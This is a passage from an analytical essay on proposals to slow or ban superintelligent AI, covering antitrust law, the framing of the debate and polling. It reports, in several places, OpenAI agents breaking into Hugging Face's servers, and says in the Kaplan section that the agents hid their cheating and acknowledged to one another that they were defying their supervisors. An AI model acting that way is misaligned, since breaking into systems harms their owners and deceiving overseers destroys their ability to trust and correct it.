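Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. He argues that companies have a strong incentive to make AI safe because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*), and that legal liability gives them another. He thinks each company should decide for itself whether to delay, and Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that Meta held back its own Muse model.

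The Muse delay is some evidence that companies will wait even without an agreement. But customers' preferences mostly protect customers. Hugging Face had not bought the agents that broke into its servers, and customers can't reject an internal model they never use. Liability protects outsiders too, but only up to what a company can pay.

Amodei shares some of Zuckerberg's faith in competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he also thinks competition pushes companies to cut corners. Zuckerberg's refusal to slow down makes a slowdown harder for other companies, because if Meta keeps going at full speed, it will gain on rivals that slow down and give them a reason to speed up again.

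Many people who worry about superintelligence think the companies are offering too little. Lifland wants an international slowdown lasting many years and would cap the compute that companies use for AI research. This would slow the work that continued during Anthropic's six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race while setting them a "woefully inadequate" standard of safety. Casar and Sanders have proposed that a government department make the decision instead of the companies.

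Amodei rejects calls for a pause, arguing that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely. That may be sincere, but it leaves the judgement about safety to a company with a great deal to lose by stopping.

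### Competition law

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit their output. The European ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

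The carmakers held back an improvement that would have helped the public, while AI companies would be holding back something they consider dangerous. But companies can't rely on good intentions as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected public safety. The court held that if competition was bad for safety in their profession, the engineers should take that argument to Congress.

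The legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can hack is legally much safer than agreeing not to train a better model. Anthropic's six-week delay should be lawful because it involves no agreement with anyone else. Pachocki's common limits are less clearly lawful. If several companies discussed a limit and then all adopted it, a court might find that they had made an agreement, even without a signed contract. In the United States, customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses, which may deter companies even if the government has no objection.

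Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a slowdown proposed by the leading AI companies, because it could also save those companies money and protect their position. A startup that depends on their models can't easily tell whether they are holding back a better model for safety or for profit.

Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Whether a slowdown would qualify is unclear, and President Trump is unlikely to try. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, with a regulator present to make sure nobody discusses prices.

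### What would make the promise binding

A voluntary slowdown lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop on its own, then dropped the promise less than three years later. It describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, and it decides for itself which models advance the frontier. It also went public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay, so it now has public shareholders who may object to the next delay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't oblige them to keep any particular promise.

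Outsiders currently can't tell how much a delay changes what a company would have done anyway. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and was moving its chips to post-training as planned. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably by checking how the chips were being used, provided they could announce a broken promise without the company's permission.

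Existing law could add some pressure. If Anthropic put its waiting period into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, it could be penalized for breaking it. Investors might also be able to sue a listed company that lied about a pause. But these laws mainly punish companies that break their commitments secretly. Anthropic could still abandon the waiting period openly by publishing a weaker framework.

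A contract between rivals could include much larger penalties, but it would be the sort of agreement that competition law forbids. A statute avoids both problems, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring and can't withdraw when compliance becomes expensive. Amodei now asks for a statute, which would make Meta slow down too. He wants it to let the government block internal training and use as well as releases, and let an agency substantially lengthen the waiting period.

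## How each side describes the choice

Amodei calls his plan for slower development "pacing", which makes it sound like good judgement and suggests that development would still reach its goal. Trump, who wants no slowdown, describes slower development as "putting on brakes", which makes it sound like obstruction.

Framing a choice means deciding what to say it is about, which differs from making a claim. If a city plans to close a street to cars, some residents will talk about children's safety and others about shopkeepers' income, and both groups may be accurate. Still, people who frame a choice usually rely on claims that others can check, and they always leave something out. A listener can believe only true statements about an AI ban and still support a law that does something quite different from what they expected.

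### An attack on knowledge

In December 2025 Daniel Castro argued in The Dispatch, an American magazine, that a ban on superintelligence would be an attack on science. Castro works at ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. In its summary of his article, ITIF warns against "outlawing the advancement of knowledge itself" and against breaking with an American tradition of free thought and innovation. Castro would instead deal with the risks by monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems.

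Castro points to a harm that is easy to overlook, since nobody can identify the patient whom an unbuilt model would have cured. His description fits some proposals well, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would restrict what scientists may study and publish. It fits the Statement on Superintelligence much less well, because the ban proposed there would leave today's models legal and allow considerable improvements to them. How much a ban would set back science depends on how much scientific progress requires systems above the ban's limit. A ban at today's frontier could set it back a lot, since general-purpose models have begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A ban on superintelligence would have little effect on science until somebody was close to building it.

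Two of the supporting claims have not held up well. ITIF's summary describes current AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", but seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also claims that history shows countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. But American biologists briefly paused their riskiest DNA experiments in 1974, and the United States went on to lead the biotechnology industry. A short pause is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent ban.

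### "You can't ban something that doesn't exist"

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about AI's social and economic effects, thinks there is no superintelligence to ban. (He is not the Jared Kaplan who works at Anthropic.) His July 2026 article in Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." It replies to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty against superintelligence.

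Taken literally, this is wrong, since many countries forbid human cloning even though nobody is known to have cloned a human. But everybody knows what a human clone would be, and Kaplan argues more convincingly that no clear test separates superintelligence from existing systems, or the research that leads to it from the research that doesn't. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take today's frontier models off the market. He doesn't think satellite images would help either, because a large data center might be used to mine bitcoin or stream films. He compares treating every large data center as a superintelligence project to assuming that all speedboats off South America are carrying drugs.

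The difficulty of deciding whether GPT-6 Astra would be illegal under the Sanders-Casar bill supports Kaplan's argument about testing. The speedboat comparison is less convincing, because a coastguard can stop a boat and look inside. Inspectors could similarly check a data center, and a compute threshold would give them a limit to measure against. Kaplan wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, so his proposal also requires someone to decide which systems those are.

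Kaplan's deeper reason for calm is that computers have no goals of their own. The day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he took it as proof of this, since the system had finished its assigned task and reported the results. But Axios has since reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Kaplan would call that a bug, meaning a failure to carry out people's intentions. He may be right, but software with a bug can break into a company's servers whether or not it has goals. To judge whether his calm is justified, we would need to know how often and how badly capable systems depart from their instructions.

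He also expects self-improvement to run into limits, and gives the example of a web browser, which can never fetch a page before the user asks for it. There surely are limits, but they could be far above human ability.

Some critics suspect that talk of extinction is advertising. Kaplan thinks that alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model gave the company free publicity before it sold shares. A frightening description of a product could still be true even if the company profits from it, and researchers outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, also warn of extinction.

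### Drugs and food trucks

Supporters of a ban often present it as ordinary safety law. Stuart Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition", and then described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction. His remark appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the statement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, often compares the idea to drug approval. Casar has complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

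These comparisons make it seem natural that the developer should have to prove its product safe. People don't usually call it a ban on medicine when a regulator refuses to let a company sell an untested drug.

But a drug company knows what it has to show, and it can test this by giving the drug to some patients and a placebo to others and comparing the results. Nobody has an accepted test for whether people could control a superintelligence. Drug regulators also let companies make a new drug and try it on volunteers, whereas people who fear superintelligence are afraid of the trial itself. And a drug agency doesn't ask whether the public wants the drug to exist, while the statement requires public support.

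The comparison therefore works best for Aguirre's wording, under which a developer takes its evidence to an authority. It hardly works for the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill, because no evidence of safety would be enough.

### Arms control

Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, takes the comparison further in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, in which he speaks only for himself. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. According to Browne, leading AI scientists now say the opposite, that there is no technical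 means in sight of controlling AI more intelligent than people. He adds that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

Thinking of AI as a weapon makes it easy to see why one country's law isn't enough and why inspections matter. But the risk from superintelligence can't be calculated, as the physicists could calculate theirs in 1945. We have only experts' opinions, which varied a great deal in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues used.

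The other big difference is that AI has civilian uses, such as writing software. Giving up warheads takes nothing away from the public, but a ban on AI research or on powerful general-purpose models would take away some of those uses.

Comparing AI to drugs also suggests different laws than comparing it to nuclear weapons. If AI is like a drug, we should expect developers to submit applications, with evidence, to an agency that sometimes approves them. If it is like a nuclear weapon, we should expect inspectors, prison sentences and perhaps the threat of force. The Sanders-Casar bill contains some of each, which helps explain why its supporters can use either comparison without saying anything false.

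### Oligarchs and sovereignty

In September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the bill as one "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This combines two fears that don't fit together very well. If nobody can control the machine, it hardly matters who owns it, and a public project run by elected officials would be just as dangerous. Ownership matters a great deal if someone can control it, but then competition law, taxes or public ownership might be better remedies than a ban.

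Many Americans hold both fears, which is reasonable while it is unclear which is right. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that in the poll the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of the concentration of power in whoever created it. Talking about oligarchs is a good way to bring these people together, but it doesn't show whether this particular ban would weaken the leading companies. That depends on where the limit is and what the companies may keep.

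Browne prefers to talk about national sovereignty. Politicians usually use "AI sovereignty" to mean that a country has its own chips, data centers and models. Browne argues that a country isn't sovereign if AI escapes human control, so real sovereignty requires prohibition. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence within its borders and then build a coalition to ban it worldwide.

Browne's framing is a clever way to interest nationalists in a treaty, but he goes too far when he calls prohibition "a sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control. A British law would bind Google DeepMind's laboratories in London but nobody in California or Beijing. A treaty that could bind people there would need inspectors, whose visits many governments would consider a loss of sovereignty.

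Browne also thinks that, in principle, all governments should be able to agree, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That premise is almost true by definition, but Trump could accept it and still refuse to sign, because he doesn't believe the technology will be uncontrollable.

### The middle way

People who want regulation usually describe it as the sensible position between recklessness and a halt. The AI Policy Institute, an American AI research and polling group, does this in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which finds that most voters want safe deployment "rather than an outright ban or a total laissez-faire approach". Castro also claims the middle ground, but with much lighter rules. People who want a ban claim it too, in a way. The announcement of the Statement on Superintelligence recommends controllable AI tools for health, energy and education,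 which would mean neither racing towards superintelligence nor giving up on AI.

Almost any proposal falls between two more extreme ones. Putting government evaluators inside AI companies looks moderate compared with a ban but drastic compared with voluntary audits. Amodei's proposed slowdown falls between Zuckerberg's position and Sanders's.

Being in the middle is no evidence that a policy will work. If a bridge can carry 10 tons, and one engineer wants a limit of 8 tons while another wants 40, a compromise of 24 would allow loads heavy enough to collapse it. Describing regulation as a middle course usefully reminds people that they have more than two options. But it leaves out the question that supporters of a ban care about most, which is whether the rules could contain the systems they allow.

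### When "ban or regulate" is a false choice

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen said in September, "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including mandatory safeguards and testing. His position is hard to classify as either a ban or regulation. The headline of Cappelletti's article on the Sanders-Casar bill also combines the two, since the bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI. Regulation can also include bans. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, and every licensing system forbids the activity to people without a licence.

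Whether a proposal is called a ban matters less than how it would treat a developer whose evidence of safety is inconclusive. Aguirre's wording and Anthropic's October bill are both regulation, but Aguirre's wording would stop that developer, while Anthropic's bill would usually let it continue.

The choice between a ban and licensing is real if a company learns how to control superintelligence. A licensing authority could then approve the company's model, but the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill would still forbid it. The choice is also real if most people don't want superintelligence even if it can be perfectly controlled.

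Politics can force a choice too. A Congress that struggles to pass any AI law might pass only one in several years, so someone who would vote for both testing rules and a ban may have to decide which to push for. A weak testing law could also leave legislators feeling they had dealt with the problem.

### Who supports a prohibition

Both sides say the public agrees with them, and both have polls to cite. The Future of Life Institute's poll, run by the firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme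 risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop such AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. The 64% includes 30% who chose "never", a stricter position than that of the Statement on Superintelligence. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

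Tegmark used this last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% includes the undecided and some people who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Neither group wants a ban, though they may not want a race.

The same survey asked about several policies separately, so people could support more than one. It found 73% in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and 64% in favour of an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. These figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have supported both and evidently didn't think they had to choose between a pause and regulation. At least a few people who work in AI must also have supported both unrestricted and heavily regulated development, which is harder to explain. In that group, 52% supported unrestricted development, while heavily regulated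 development was the most popular approach.

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute tested wording very close to the statement's own on 1,004 likely voters (*AI Principles*, 2026). The item would prohibit superintelligence "until there is broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably, "with strong public support". Of those who answered, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% weren't sure. (Rounding takes the total above 100.) This is good evidence of support, but the item appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", after several questions about human control, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts in front of them. Respondents were also less certain about prohibition than about whether operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly, which 83% agreed with and only 14% were unsure about.

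### Too fast is not the same as stop

AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a simpler question about the pace of AI development between 24 and 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face disclosure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

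That is the third 64% result in a year of polling, and it concerns the speed of AI development. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a ban, a six-week delay or better schools.

Other polls confirm that many people dislike the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll that offered a "not sure" option. In it, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% about the right pace, 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The share choosing "too fast" is almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, while the shares for the other answers are lower. This suggests that most people who say the pace is too fast would still say so when they can answer "not sure", though the polls were seven months apart. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure, about half, from a September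 survey of voters.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development, while two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Fox question did not offer a ban as an option, so we don't know how many of those who favoured careful development would have chosen one. Voters disagreed much more about who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

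### The same ban against different alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 is the clearest evidence that answers depend on the alternatives offered. According to the questions in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", until research proved that they would be safe. The "guardrails" option would require companies to build in safety measures, and "no regulation" would leave users responsible for anything illegal.

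| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban on local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centers, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Campaigners for a ban could truthfully say that voters support it by almost four to one, and opponents that voters reject it by three to one, because most voters prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The institute interprets the 63% support for a ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", which seems right.

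However, the wording favors the guardrails option. It would require models to have guardrails that address extreme risks, including by preventing AI "from evading human control". Supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to do that. They could say that voters had to choose between a ban and a solution, and sensibly chose the solution. A question that offered guardrails "which may or may not work" would be a fairer test, and might well produce a closer result.

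The ban in the question is also stricter than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because it covers any model more powerful than today's. In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they "can demonstrate they can control them", which is effectively a conditional ban. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with this and also preferred guardrails to a "ban". Some of them may have been reacting to the different limit, and others to the word "ban".

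The AP-NORC and AI Policy Institute polls differ on which age group is more worried about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about AI's pace than people over 60. In the institute's poll, concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. AP-NORC drew its sample at random from a panel designed to represent the country, while the institute surveyed volunteers from online panels. The questions also weren't identical, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the use of volunteers.

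### Ban, pause and regulation

Separate polls can't isolate the effect of a single word, because their samples and dates also differ. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov ran an experiment on support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One group saw only the question, a second also saw an argument for the pause, and a third saw arguments on both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively, so the arguments made hardly any difference. All three groups were asked about a "pause", so the experiment doesn't show whether a "ban" would have received less support.

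*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer because it put several policies to the same people, although its subject is AI that might have experiences of its own. Among the public, 31% agreed with a government ban and 41% disagreed, while 66% agreed that governments should regulate immediately. Among AI researchers, 66% opposed bans and opinion was almost evenly split on immediate regulation. The difference between the public's 31% and 66% is too large for the sample to explain. But a ban restricts more than most regulation, so people may have been responding to the policy and not just the label.

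Pollsters can also make a pause more attractive by attaching regulation to it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. Verasight first told respondents that some experts had proposed a "temporary pause" on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". The pause was supported by 67% and opposed by 16%. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar plan, and Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds backed it. Because the plan combines a temporary pause, a regulator and a permanent ban, the result can't show how many wanted the permanent ban.

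Polls find support for some kind of government action almost regardless of how the question is worded. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. The University of Maryland (2025) found that bipartisan majorities were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but still favoured all five regulatory proposals it put to them.

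Fear of extinction varies much more with how the question is worded. According to the Common Dreams headline, 63% of Americans fear that AI "could" end humanity. The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026 whether this was likely, and 27% said it was, according to Jain in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The July break-in may have raised that number, but a member of Congress probably still risks little at the next election by voting against a popular ban.
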